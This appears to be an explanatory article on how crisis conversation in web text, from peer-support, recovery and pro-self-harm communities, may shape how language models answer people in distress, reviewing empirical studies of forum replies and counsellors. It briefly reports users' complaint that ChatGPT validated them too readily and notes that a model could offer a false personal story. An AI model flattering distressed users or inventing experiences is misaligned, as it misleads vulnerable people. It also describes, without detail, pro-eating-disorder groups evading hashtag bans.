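# How crisis conversation in pretraining data shapes the way language models answer people in distress

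## How does training text affect what a chatbot says to someone in distress?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Before a model can hold a conversation, its developer trains it on an enormous collection of text, called a corpus, most of it from the web. Web text includes many exchanges in which one person writes about despair, self-harm or an eating disorder and others reply. Some took place in support or recovery groups, and some in groups whose members encourage one another to harm themselves.

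People now take the same troubles to chatbots. In the newest official estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that this estimate may change materially as its methods improve. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so the same share would be roughly 1.35 million people a week. Many more people bring milder troubles. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit posts and found users who preferred the chatbot to other people because it was always there and did not judge them or tire of them.

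### From web text to an assistant

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The developer cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that did follow. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is kind or safe, so a model lowers it by predicting whichever kind of reply usually appears in a given context, careful or cruel.

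Developers often pretrain a model on trillions of tokens, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Suppose someone gives it the line "I can't see the point of anything lately" (an invented message, as are the continuations below). The base model may carry on in the same voice, with another sentence about not sleeping. If a username and a date appear above the line, it may produce a forum thread in which another member writes that last winter felt the same and asks what has been going on. Under a different heading, the line could become part of a song or a short story. Running the model again on the same text can produce a different continuation.

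A base model can answer distress in the manner of many different communities, and the surrounding text makes some manners more probable than others. It also picks up each community's conversational norms, which are regular expectations about how to answer a given kind of message. Members of one group may expect a reply to a newcomer to begin with the replier's own experience, while members of another may expect practical advice. Norms also affect what people post. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) cites earlier work on Reddit norms that encourage candid disclosure. A model can learn from text how often a certain reply follows a certain post. The text probably contains less evidence of disapproval, because a moderator who deletes a bad reply may also delete the evidence that it broke a rule.

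Midtraining is a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, and some researchers count it as a separate stage. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), the model still predicts the next token, but the developer adds high-quality specialist material and examples of instructions with their answers. Another survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), reports that Apple pretrained one model on 6.3 trillion tokens, then continued on 1 trillion tokens with less weight on low-quality web pages and more on code and mathematics, and finished with 100 billion tokens of longer documents. Such choices could affect how a model handles crisis conversation even when nobody has it in mind. If a developer's quality scores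 rate forum threads poorly, giving less weight to low-quality web text also gives less weight to the threads in which strangers comfort one another. After midtraining on instructions and answers, the model might already be somewhat more likely to treat the invented message as something to answer.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It uses far less text than pretraining, often by several orders of magnitude. Typically, the developer first trains the model on example conversations in which an assistant responds well, then trains it on rewards. In reward training, the model produces replies, people or other models score them, and the training makes the kinds of reply that score well more probable. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes reward training on suicide and self-harm in particular. Anthropic bases its idea of an appropriate reply partly on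 people's feedback about how Claude should act and partly on data it generates from its own thinking about Claude's character. After such training, a model that receives "I can't see the point of anything lately" replies to the person instead of continuing the post. It might say that this sounds hard, ask how long it has been going on, and suggest talking to a friend or a doctor.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, the people who answer strangers on forums are among the characters from which the Assistant comes, and it might keep some of their manner. That last step is an inference, since the proposal concerns assistants in general. Anthropic is confident that the account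 captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure how complete it is or whether it will hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

Anthropic distinguishes between itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users who talk to those products. If neither the operator nor the user has told the model how to respond, the assistant's answer to the invented message is a default reply. An operator who sets up a cheerful shopping helper, or a user who asks for blunt advice, will get a different reply.

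A person using a finished product may never see the model's default reply unaltered. On its own chat site, Anthropic gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the user's first message and includes guidance on sensitive conversations. The company runs its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. A separate small model also scans conversations on the site and can bring up a banner with helpline details, so a helpline number on the screen may not come from the main model's training. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, sorts such measures into a model layer, a product layer and a policy layer. Training text acts on the model layer, while the banner belongs to the product layer.

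### Disclosures and requests

The invented message contains no question. It is a disclosure, a message in which a person reveals distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. In a request for harmful information, a person asks for facts they could use to hurt themselves. A model that withholds those facts avoids the most direct harm, even if the rest of its reply is clumsy. A disclosure gives the model no such facts to withhold, and any response, including a refusal, is a way of treating the person. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a system that cuts off the conversation effectively abandons someone in a moment of crisis, which may itself be a harm.

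Anthropic divides its single-message tests into requests that carry a clear risk, benign requests (about research on suicide prevention, for instance) and ambiguous messages. The ambiguous group includes indirect expressions of distress, along with fiction and research. A model can therefore do very well on the clear-risk requests and still respond badly to "I can't see the point of anything lately."

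Part of the trouble is that that line could come from someone who is bored at work, someone with depression or someone thinking about suicide. Clinicians separate explicit statements of suicidal thoughts from implicit signs, such as a person's remark that they have become a burden or feel cut off from others. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the implicit signs as harder to detect. They add that people can move towards crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation.

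OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary by itself may mean something very different after signs of distress, even if those signs appeared in a separate conversation. A model that misses a disclosure is therefore more likely to mishandle the request that follows it. OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about warning signs so that ChatGPT can take them into account later.

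### What a model can learn from this text

Text about suicide and self-harm can teach a model facts about these subjects, how to recognize distress, and how to respond to it. These are separate abilities, and a model may be good at one and poor at another.

The facts include what a helpline does, which treatments have evidence behind them and what raises or lowers a person's risk. For example, Saltz and Leibowicz say that past self-harm and suicide attempts predict later risk better than anything else. They also say that a clinician and a patient write a safety plan together, listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, so a helpline number alone is not a safety plan. The facts also include information that could help someone hurt themselves. A model can learn most of these facts from clinical articles, encyclopaedias and news reports, without reading any forum posts.

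Recognition means connecting a person's words with the state the person may be in. Forums probably supply language for this that clinical text lacks. A textbook lists the signs of depression in a professional's vocabulary, whereas people in trouble write in slang, with jokes and understatement, or mention the important thing in passing. Such writing is plentiful. Aghakhani and Rezapour collected 4.7 million posts from 47 mental health communities on Reddit, covering less than three years and leaving out all comments. Their count doesn't show how much of this writing any developer used.

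A way of answering is a pattern in what people write after a disclosure, such as sharing an experience, giving advice, asking a question, disagreeing, or pointing to a helpline or other human help (a crisis referral). Saltz and Leibowicz describe a skilled clinician as someone who validates a patient's pain and also gently challenges distorted thinking. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research in which volunteers supporting their peers struggled even to offer validation that was appropriate and felt genuine. A model could state the clinical advice correctly when asked for it but ignore it when replying to a disclosure, because the model draws on different learned text for a question about good practice than for a message from a person in distress.

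Removing text from a corpus can affect all of these at once, because a single page usually contains all of them. Suppose someone posts the invented message in a thread and six people reply. The post shows how people express distress, the replies show how others answer it, and one reply may explain what happens when you ring a helpline. A filter that drops whole pages if they mention suicide or self-harm removes all of this. If the thread comes from a community that encourages self-harm, the filter removes replies that no developer wants a model to imitate, but also evidence of how people in distress write. A crude filter may also drop a thread from a recovery group, because it uses much of the same vocabulary.

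If a developer removes crisis conversations from the training data, the model may lose some kinds of knowledge more than others. Other sources can supply the missing facts fairly easily, but the phrases a particular community uses may appear nowhere else. Novels and advice columns also contain replies to unhappy people, though in a different style from forum replies. A developer could therefore end up with a model that knows the clinical facts about self-harm but fails to notice when a user is talking about it. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in practice and how much text a developer would have to remove first.

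### Why the influence is hard to see

Tracing a chatbot's reply back to its training text is hard, partly because companies say little about what their corpora contain. Saltz and Leibowicz report that laboratories work largely in isolation on suicide and self-harm, and that legal sensitivity and competition limit what they share. When OpenAI and Anthropic explain how they improve replies to people at risk, they describe post-training, system prompts and product changes, but neither mentions choosing or removing pretraining text. Outsiders usually cannot find out whether a given forum was in the corpus, let alone how often the model trained on it.

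The other obstacle is post-training, which obscures much of what pretraining taught. Users in Jung and colleagues' study complained that ChatGPT validated them too readily. The model might have learned this habit from peer-support threads, where members often affirm one another. But reward training could produce it without any forum data, since, as Saltz and Leibowicz note, scoring systems that learn from human feedback favour agreeable answers. Because the replies would look the same either way, a researcher would have to compare the assistant with its own base model, or train two models on different corpora and give both the same post-training. The first method requires access to the base model, and the second is expensive.

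OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safe behaviour is harder to maintain over a long conversation than in reply to a single message. Post-training may have less effect as the conversation goes on, allowing patterns learned from web text in pretraining to reappear. But the model also has many pages of the user's own words to continue from, and next-token prediction would make it drift towards the user's mood regardless of which forums were in the corpus.

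## How do peer-support and recovery communities answer people in distress?

On a peer-support forum, the people who reply have had similar troubles and are not acting as professionals. Common norms for replies are sharing one's own experience, validation, advice, reassurance, asking questions and referral. If someone posts "I can't see the point of anything lately", one member might tell a story of their own. Others might say that it sounds exhausting, suggest a daily walk, promise that it will pass, ask whether something has happened, or urge the person to see a doctor.

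Storytelling tends to encourage more storytelling. *Reddit as a "Safe Space"*, a study of posts in 16 mental health communities on Reddit, cites earlier research that people who see others tell their stories feel more comfortable telling their own and pick up words for doing so. Researchers have much better counts of some kinds of reply than of others.

### How much empathy do peer replies contain?

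The most detailed counts come from Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. They took 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, about 70% of them from TalkLife, a large peer-support network, and the rest from 55 mental health communities on Reddit (subreddits). Their scheme, EPITOME, looks for three things in a reply:

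- An emotional reaction expresses warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" is a weak one, because it only hints at the feeling, and "I feel really sad for you" is a strong one.
- An interpretation communicates an understanding of what the poster feels or has been through. "I understand how you feel" is weak. Naming the feeling, or describing a similar experience of one's own, is strong.
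- An exploration asks about something the post left out. "What happened?" is weak, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

Eight trained annotators scored each reply 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on each measure. Their agreement averaged 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

| Kind of empathy | TalkLife replies with any (strong only) | Reddit replies with any (strong only) |
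|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | 48% (7%) | 34% (5%) |
| Interpretation | 22% (19%) | 47% (43%) |
| Exploration | 27% (16%) | 16% (12%) |

TalkLife members more often expressed concern, while Reddit members more often said they understood. The mix of these responses that a model learns would therefore depend on which sites its developer collected data from.

EPITOME counts sharing a similar experience as a strong interpretation, so the figures do not separate "this must be terrifying" from "I get these attacks too". A chatbot could honestly write only the first. A reply that offers only advice or facts scores zero on all three counts, which puts "Try talking to friends" in the same category as abuse, even though it may be useful advice.

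Sharma and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges. The average reply scored 1.09 out of 6. Scores didn't rise with experience. Over three years, members' emotional reactions fell by 36%, while interpretations and explorations barely changed. Posters gave 45% more likes to strongly empathic replies than to replies without empathy. But replies with strong explorations, which ask the poster questions, got 44% fewer likes and 47% more responses than replies without any exploration. A developer who used likes to select good replies would therefore tend to discard the questions that keep a conversation going.

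A high EPITOME score also does not prove that an answer is good. When Sharma and colleagues hid the original post from their classifier, its accuracy on emotional reactions in TalkLife replies fell only from 79.9% to 79.4%. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) mentions a similar finding by Lee and colleagues, that models tend not to use what the first speaker wrote. Much of the score seems to reflect phrasing, so a stock phrase can score well even when it does not fit the post.

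### Rules and replies on r/SuicideWatch

r/SuicideWatch is a Reddit forum that describes itself as "peer support for anyone struggling with suicidal thoughts". Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces*, collected 59,607 posts and 149,144 comments from it, dating from May 2023 to February 2024. According to their summary of the forum's guidelines, members may not use tough love or guilt-tripping, and may not troll or promote suicide. The guidelines also advise against recommending particular therapies, self-help strategies or medications. The suggestion of a daily walk would probably go against that advice, however kindly someone meant it.

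Eight active moderators oversee a forum that had more than 516,000 members in February 2025. The dataset averages roughly 200 posts and 500 comments a day. *The Language of Social Support in Social Media* (De Choudhury and Kıcıman, 2017) describes how moderators of such communities mostly read comments by hand, sometimes with the help of votes and reports from members. Votes and reports take time to build up, so a person in crisis may read a bad reply, and a web crawler may save it, before anyone removes it.

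Someone who posts in despair in these communities may well receive one or two short sentences, or nothing. In Shimgekar and colleagues' data, 19.5% of posts had no comments, the average was 2.5 comments per post, and the median comment was 11 words long.

The researchers sorted posts using the Interpersonal Theory of Suicide, which holds that suicidal behaviour is most likely when a person feels cut off from others, feels like a burden, and has lost some of the ordinary fear of death and pain. They then counted different kinds of words in the comments on each type of post. Comments to people who felt like a burden used the most tentative words, scoring 0.104 on the study's scale, against 0.097 for posts about isolation and 0.085 for posts that suggested the lost fear. Comments on posts that suggested the lost fear mentioned health more (0.032, against 0.028 for isolation and 0.025 for burden)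 and used the past tense slightly more.

Nearly all these differences are statistically significant, but with so many comments even a trivial difference would be. Some are so small that the paper's text reverses them. The text says negative emotion was highest in comments to isolated people, but the table shows it marginally higher in comments on posts that suggested the loss of fear. Members do seem to adjust their replies to the post, but only slightly.

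In the researchers' reading, commenters on the 1,508 posts that showed all three risk factors were more likely to bring up their own suicide attempts, and some were openly pessimistic. An account of a suicide attempt can comfort or harm depending on how the person tells it, and safe-messaging guidelines address this.

The evidence for this pattern is a list of words that distinguish one set of comments from another. "Probiotics" is fourth on the list, so a handful of threads may have had a large effect. Some of the comments may also come from people seeking help, since about 15,200 people both posted and commented, and some of them were presumably adding to their own threads. Several of the "responses" that the paper quotes read like a person describing their own crisis. A language model trained on these pages has the same problem, because a single thread can mix the words of the person in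 distress with those of the people answering, making them hard to tell apart.

### Do some replies help more than others?

De Choudhury and Kıcıman studied whether the comments people receive affect their chance of posting about suicide later. They used data from 14 mental health subreddits and r/SuicideWatch from February to November 2014. They found 440 people who posted only in the mental health subreddits for the first six months and then posted on r/SuicideWatch in the next three. For comparison, they drew 440 others at random from 28,831 users who never posted there.

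They treated each word or two-word phrase in a comment a little like a drug that some people receive and others do not, and tested 11,278 of them. A plain comparison would mislead, since people who hear "stay strong" may already be worse off than people who don't. So for each phrase they estimated every person's propensity score, which is the probability of receiving that phrase given everything the person had written and received beforehand. They sorted people into ten layers (strata) with similar scores and compared outcomes within each layer. If a layer *s* holds *n*ₛ people, and the shares who later posted on r/SuicideWatch are *t*ₛ among those who received the phrase and *c*ₛ among those who did not, the estimated effect is

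effect = Σ *n*ₛ(*t*ₛ − *c*ₛ) / Σ *n*ₛ

For example, if the shares are 60% and 40% in a layer of 100 people, and equal in a layer of 300, the effect is 5 percentage points. Two raters, one of them a mental health professional, read pairs of posts to check whether the people in each layer were alike. In the lowest three layers they often weren't, so the final estimates exclude those layers.

People who received a comment with the word "gently" were 31 points less likely to post on r/SuicideWatch later. Those who received "stay strong" were 52 points more likely to, compared with 53 points for "am sorry" and 31 points for "proud". The raters then classified 200 comments containing the phrases most strongly associated with lower or higher risk. Among comments with lower-risk phrases, 31% offered esteem support, meaning confidence in the person's abilities, and 23% offered network support, a sense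 of belonging among people with similar experience. Among comments with higher-risk phrases, 40% simply acknowledged the poster's feelings or situation and 23% gave information or advice.

The results are too weak, at least for the protective phrases, to show that encouragement and belonging protect people while validation and advice do not. Of the 20 phrases listed as protective, 18 fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a search through 11,278 phrases would produce hundreds that pass it by chance. The test comparing the two mixtures of support has a printed statistic of 5.92 with five degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3, but the paper reports it as less than 0.001. The harmful-looking phrases have much stronger statistics, so chance is a poor explanation for them. But that list also includes "suicide", "medication" and "depressed",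 which commenters probably use when a person already seems to be in danger.

The outcome, posting on r/SuicideWatch, is also hard to interpret. Posting there is a way of asking for help, and a commenter who recommended the forum to someone in trouble would have made it more likely. Because half the sample went on to post there, a difference of 50 points in the sample is weak evidence of anyone's risk in ordinary life.

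Soldaini, Walsh and colleagues (2018), in *Helping or Hurting?*, looked at a shorter span, a single thread. They selected 1,040 threads from ReachOut, an Australian mental health forum for young people. Each thread opened with a post whose author might be at risk, and they examined whether the same person's last post in the thread still showed distress. People had labelled only 1,227 of the 64,079 posts in the dataset, enough for just 42 threads, so an existing classifier supplied most of the labels.

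The best model predicted the final state with a macro-F1 of 0.69. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over both outcomes so that the more common one doesn't dominate. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 0.43. A model given only the distressed person's own posts scored 0.64, so those posts held most of the information that predicted how a thread ended, and other people's replies added about 0.05.

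In threads that ended better, repliers more often mentioned home, family and religion, or school and counselling. Distressed posters who mentioned family were less likely to recover by the end. After reading 20 threads, the researchers suggested that posters usually mentioned family because of conflict with them, while repliers did so to remind posters of people who loved them. The word "proud" in a reply was associated with a better ending on ReachOut, but with later posts about suicide on Reddit. Single words had little influence on the ReachOut model, so its result is only weak evidence against the Reddit finding, but the difference is a reason not to build a list of good and bad phrases from either study.

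Neither study can establish that a reply caused what happened next. Repliers respond to what the person writes, so people in the worst state tend to get different replies than others do. The threads of people who later posted on r/SuicideWatch contained 62,024 comments, against 41,894 for the comparison group, but this difference doesn't show that comments are dangerous. Propensity scores can correct for differences that show up in the text, but not for a job loss or an earlier attempt that a person never mentions.

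De Choudhury and Kıcıman acknowledge that their data don't meet two assumptions that such causal claims require. The first is that nothing unmeasured affects both the comments a person gets and the outcome. The second is that a comment to one person doesn't affect anyone else, which is unlikely in a public forum. Soldaini and colleagues found people whose state changed without any meaningful exchange in the thread, perhaps because of private messages, other threads or events offline. An experiment that assigned replies at random would give much stronger evidence, but deliberately giving people in crisis a reply that might be worse is hard to defend.

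### Recovery communities

Members of a recovery community share an aim, such as staying sober or recovering from an eating disorder, and that aim changes what makes a good reply. *Using Large Language Models to Understand Suicidality* (Bauer, Norel and colleagues, 2024) compared the wording of 2.9 million posts from 30 subreddits and found that the language differs too, with the forums on addiction and alcoholism forming their own group. Posts on r/SuicideWatch that did not resemble that forum's typical post most often resembled those on r/Depression. The paper covered only posts, and none of the studies above reports replies in recovery groups separately. The customs below are familiar from the groups themselves, but without counts of how often they appear in replies.

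Recovery groups keep track of how long their members have been sober. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous collect tokens for reaching milestones, and some online groups show a count of days beside each username. Members congratulate someone who reaches thirty days and welcome someone who posts on their first day. Many also ask others to hold them to account. They may have a sponsor, a more experienced member they can call before they drink, or they may promise the group each morning to stay sober until night. "Have you called your sponsor?" is a caring question in that setting, but it makes no sense to someone who has never joined a group or decided to stop drinking.

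People often post about relapse, and members typically thank them for coming back, treat the slip as something to learn from, and ask what led up to it. There is more disagreement about whether someone who relapses should restart their count of sober days from zero. Addiction psychologists describe an abstinence violation effect, in which a person takes one slip as proof of failure and keeps using, and a public reset might make that worse. Members who dislike counting often say that a relapse doesn't erase the earlier sober days.

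Many groups also limit detail. Eating disorder recovery forums commonly ask members to leave out weights and calorie counts, and self-harm recovery forums ask them not to describe injuries. Among the topics that the ReachOut study's model found in replies, the one whose leading words included "body" and "weight" was most strongly associated with threads that ended in distress. This is consistent with the groups' caution, but it may only mean that people with eating problems attract such replies and recover slowly.

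### How trained counsellors differ

Crisis counsellors work under different conditions from people replying on forums. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) covers 80,885 conversations over a year between 408 trained counsellors and people who texted a free crisis service. Where the person completed the follow-up survey, conversations averaged 42.6 messages. A counsellor can ask a question, wait for the answer, and change their approach. Someone replying on a forum often has only one chance to respond, which may be part of the reason people there give advice before anyone has found out what is wrong.

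The survey asked whether people felt better, the same or worse, and 15,555 conversations had an answer. The researchers compared the 40 most successful counsellors with the 40 least successful, out of 113 with enough rated conversations. To make the comparison fair, they matched conversations that opened with nearly identical messages and looked at what the counsellor wrote next:

| Counsellor's response to the opening message | More successful | Less successful |
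|---|---|---|
| Checks understanding ("that sounds like...") | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Asks about suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks the person for getting in touch | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Uses hedges such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Average length in words and punctuation marks | 15.8 | 11.8 |

Checking understanding is close to what EPITOME calls interpretation, except that counsellors are trained to leave out opinions and advice at this point, and advice comes later. The more successful counsellors identified the main problem sooner and spent more of the conversation working on what the person could do about it. They used the same basic techniques as the others but fewer stock responses. When a counsellor mentioned the future or other people, the person texting became slightly more likely to do so in the next message, and people who wrote more about the future were more likely to feel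 better afterwards.

This evidence is observational too. Four-fifths of conversations had no survey answer, and people who gave up in frustration may have been less likely to send one. The more successful counsellors also received slightly longer opening messages, which tended to precede better results regardless of who answered. Feeling better at the end of a chat also doesn't mean someone will be safer a month later. Still, the people in distress reported the outcome themselves, which makes it better evidence about good replies than likes on a forum.

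### What a machine might copy

The last two columns of this table are judgements based on the evidence above, because none of these studies tested a machine that copied the norms.

| Norm | Evidence from human replies | How copying it could help | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's own experience | EPITOME counts it as strong interpretation; it seems commoner under the highest-risk posts on r/SuicideWatch | The person learns that others have felt this way | A machine has no such past, so the story would be false; a bleak one could deepen despair |
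| Validation | Interpretation appears in 22% of TalkLife replies and 47% of Reddit replies | The person feels heard | The reply may endorse a hopeless conclusion along with the feeling |
| Reassurance | "Stay strong" went with later posts on r/SuicideWatch, probably because people in a worse state heard it | It can offer brief comfort | It promises what nobody can know, and may end the conversation |
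| Advice | r/SuicideWatch discourages specific recommendations; better counsellors left more time for problem-solving | It gives a next step once the problem is clear | It may come too early, or recommend a treatment that does not suit the person |
| Questions | Explorations appear in 27% of TalkLife replies and 16% of Reddit replies; they earn fewer likes and more answers | They clear up vague messages | Endless questions could keep someone chatting who needs human help |
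| Asking about suicide | More successful counsellors did it more often after the opening message | It brings danger into the open | A machine may have no way to act on the answer |
| Referral | ReachOut replies about school and counselling went with better endings | It connects the person to human help | Old threads may name the wrong service or country; a bare referral can feel like dismissal |
| Milestones and accountability | Customary in recovery groups, but uncounted | They encourage someone who has chosen a goal | They put pressure on someone who has not |
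| Welcoming people back after relapse | Customary in recovery groups, but uncounted | It eases shame and invites honesty | Outside recovery, it could make fresh self-harm sound routine |
| Limits on detail | Customary in recovery groups; ReachOut replies about body and weight went with worse endings | They keep harmful specifics out of the reply | The machine may avoid the whole subject and leave the person feeling shut out |

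## What are the norms of communities that encourage self-harm or disordered eating?

Members of pro-self-harm communities accept, encourage or admire self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. They often treat one another as people in a recovery group would. They track progress, congratulate each other and check on anyone who is struggling, but the progress is towards harm. Most research on how members talk concerns eating disorders, so some findings may not apply to groups about suicide or self-injury.

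### How members answer one another

Chancellor's *Human-centered algorithms and ethical practices to understand deviant mental health behaviors* describes communities whose members promote self-injury, disordered eating and suicidal ideas as acceptable choices rather than dangers. If someone writes that they are exhausted and miserable, a recovery group would probably treat this as a sign of illness, but members of a pro-eating-disorder group may treat it as a moment of weakness in someone who has chosen a way of living, and encourage them to carry on.

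These communities praise persistence. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research in which members ask the group to hold them accountable to weight-loss goals, look for partners to restrict food with, and sometimes compete. They also trade advice on losing weight and hiding the loss. Making a promise to the group in the morning and checking in at night would be good practice in a sobriety forum, but in these groups it helps keep the illness going.

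In the same research, members also find real empathy, a place to vent and a sense of belonging, often after feeling stigmatized or misunderstood elsewhere. Many use anonymous names so that family and friends don't find out, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). For some, the other members may be the only people who know about their self-harm or disordered eating.

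The evidence on distrust of treatment is mixed. Soldaini and colleagues warn that even communities formed to prevent suicide can discourage professional treatment, and secrecy also makes treatment less likely. But the review *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females* includes an analysis of 57,911 posts from a large pro-anorexia discussion board. Its members appeared depressed, with high rates of self-harm and suicide attempts. Yet they were more interested in treatment than people on the other sites compared, so someone who defends the illness can also ask about getting help.

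*Recovery amid pro-anorexia* (2016), by Chancellor, Mitra and De Choudhury, analyzed more than 68 million posts from about 10,000 Tumblr users who identified themselves as having anorexia. It estimated that only half of these users would show signs of recovery after four years. The paper used survival analysis, which estimates how long something takes to happen and can include people whose records end before it happens.

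Everyone in the data used Tumblr, and anorexia often lasts for years, so the figure does not show that Tumblr slowed anyone's recovery. Signs of recovery in a person's posts are also not a clinical assessment. But the same person can encourage others to stay ill in some posts and describe getting better in others, so a label for the author may not fit every post.

### Harmful replies can be warm

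Lerman and colleagues measured the tone of these groups. They collected 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users between October 2022 and March 2023, using search terms about dieting, body image and eating disorders, and grouped the users into communities by who retweeted whom. Five of the ten largest communities were about eating disorders. Four promoted the disorders, and the fifth mostly criticised those four.

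An automatic classifier then scored the emotions in each tweet. In the pro-anorexia communities, original posts contained more sadness, fear, anger and disgust than posts about most other subjects, while replies contained more joy and love. Reddit's more strictly moderated forums on eating disorders and mental health showed a similar pattern, so a group that promotes anorexia and a support forum are hard to tell apart by emotion alone.

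The classifier measures how affectionate a reply is, but not what behavior it encourages. The hypothetical reply "I'm so proud of you, keep going" is good support for someone who has gone a month without self-harm, but dangerous for someone who has just described sticking to a starvation diet. The EPITOME scheme would have the same limitation, since it has no category for what a reply urges the person to do.

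Scores for hostile language can be even more misleading. A toxicity classifier often flagged posts from a community that criticised pro-anorexia groups, because the critics swore and used insults. Lerman and colleagues judge that these posts pose minimal risk. A developer who filtered text by toxicity score could therefore remove these posts while keeping many that encourage disordered eating.

The researchers also think the warmth helps hold people in these groups, and they compare the process to radicalization. In the theory they borrow, a person who feels worthless looks for a way to matter, finds a story that justifies extreme behaviour, and joins a network that confirms the story and crowds out other views. A pro-anorexia group offers a shared identity, comfort when the person is low, and goals that bring recognition. Most retweets in the data did stay within a single community. In *Pro-Anorexia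 and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing*, Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues (2012) found a similar separation among 491 users of the photo site Flickr, where pro-anorexia and pro-recovery users each interacted mainly with their own group.

This account of how people get drawn in is plausible but untested. Lerman and colleagues could not tell people with eating disorders from people who were only talking about them, and they had no evidence that joining the conversation made anyone ill. They credit moderation for the more recovery-oriented discussion on TikTok and on Reddit, which in 2018 banned forums that glorified anorexia. But the three platforms differ in many other ways, including who uses them. Because of the ban, Reddit data collected before 2018 may include forums that are no longer on the site.

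### Wording that changes to avoid moderation

In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some popular pro-eating-disorder hashtags and attached warnings to others. Chancellor led a study of the effects, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Georgia Tech reports that people largely stopped using the banned terms and switched to altered spellings. They created an average of 40 variants for each of the 17 moderated terms, and 107 for one of them.

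Posts with the new spellings received 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original spellings, and they mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often. The ban may have made things worse, as the university claimed in its headline, but the people who learned the new spellings may already have been the most committed or the most unwell. Comparing old and new tags cannot distinguish between these explanations.

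Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, analysed more than two million Instagram posts and found that the altered spellings used in these communities became more common and less like the original words over time. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most extreme forms. A list of banned words therefore goes out of date even if whoever wrote it knows the community's older members well. A language model has less trouble because it can work out from the surrounding text what an unfamiliar spelling probably means.

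Altered spelling doesn't reliably mark harmful text. On TikTok, Lerman and colleagues found misspelled hashtags, possibly meant to get past moderation, on videos about recovery. People discussing recovery have the same reason to avoid blocked words as people encouraging the illness.

### What happens to people who see this material

The two main reviews cover self-harm content ranging from graphic pictures to recovery stories, so they offer more evidence about exposure than about the replies in any one kind of group. *Viewing self-harm images on the internet and social media platforms* (Susi, Glover-Ford and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies, all of which reported harmful effects, such as stronger urges, escalating self-harm and comparison with other people's injuries. Nine also reported protective effects, and none established that the images caused the effects. The review excluded studies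 that looked only at words, which limits what it can show about the text that language models learn from.

*Self-harm and suicidal content online, harmful or helpful?* (Brennan, Saraiva and Mitchell, 2022) reviewed 87 studies, of which only six were experiments and only four were longitudinal. Some people said that posting eased their distress, gave them an alternative to hurting themselves, or helped them to stop. Others relived painful events, felt a heavy responsibility for the people they supported, or were pressured to harm themselves more seriously. The same picture of scars could help one viewer and harm another, or affect one viewer differently on different days.

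The few studies that followed people over time had mixed results. Arendt and colleagues surveyed 729 young adults in the United States twice for *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media* (2019), and those who had seen self-harm on Instagram were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts a month later. Brennan and colleagues describe a German panel of 1,377 people in which forum use was associated with suicidal thoughts at the time but not a month later. They also describe an experiment with 61 people who had a history of self-harm. Hopeful messages improved their attitudes to recovery, and hopeless messages had no measurable effect, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

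*Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question. The researchers asked 2,197 Americans aged 13 to 22 whether they had visited or seen websites that encouraged suicide, self-injury or disordered eating, and asked again a year later. About 18.5% said yes both times. For each problem below, the researchers included only people who had not reported that problem in the first survey, and adjusted for demographics and earlier symptoms.

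| Problem reported in the second survey | No exposure in either survey | Exposure in both surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 21.3% | 33.4% |
| Self-injury | 10.2% | 25.7% |
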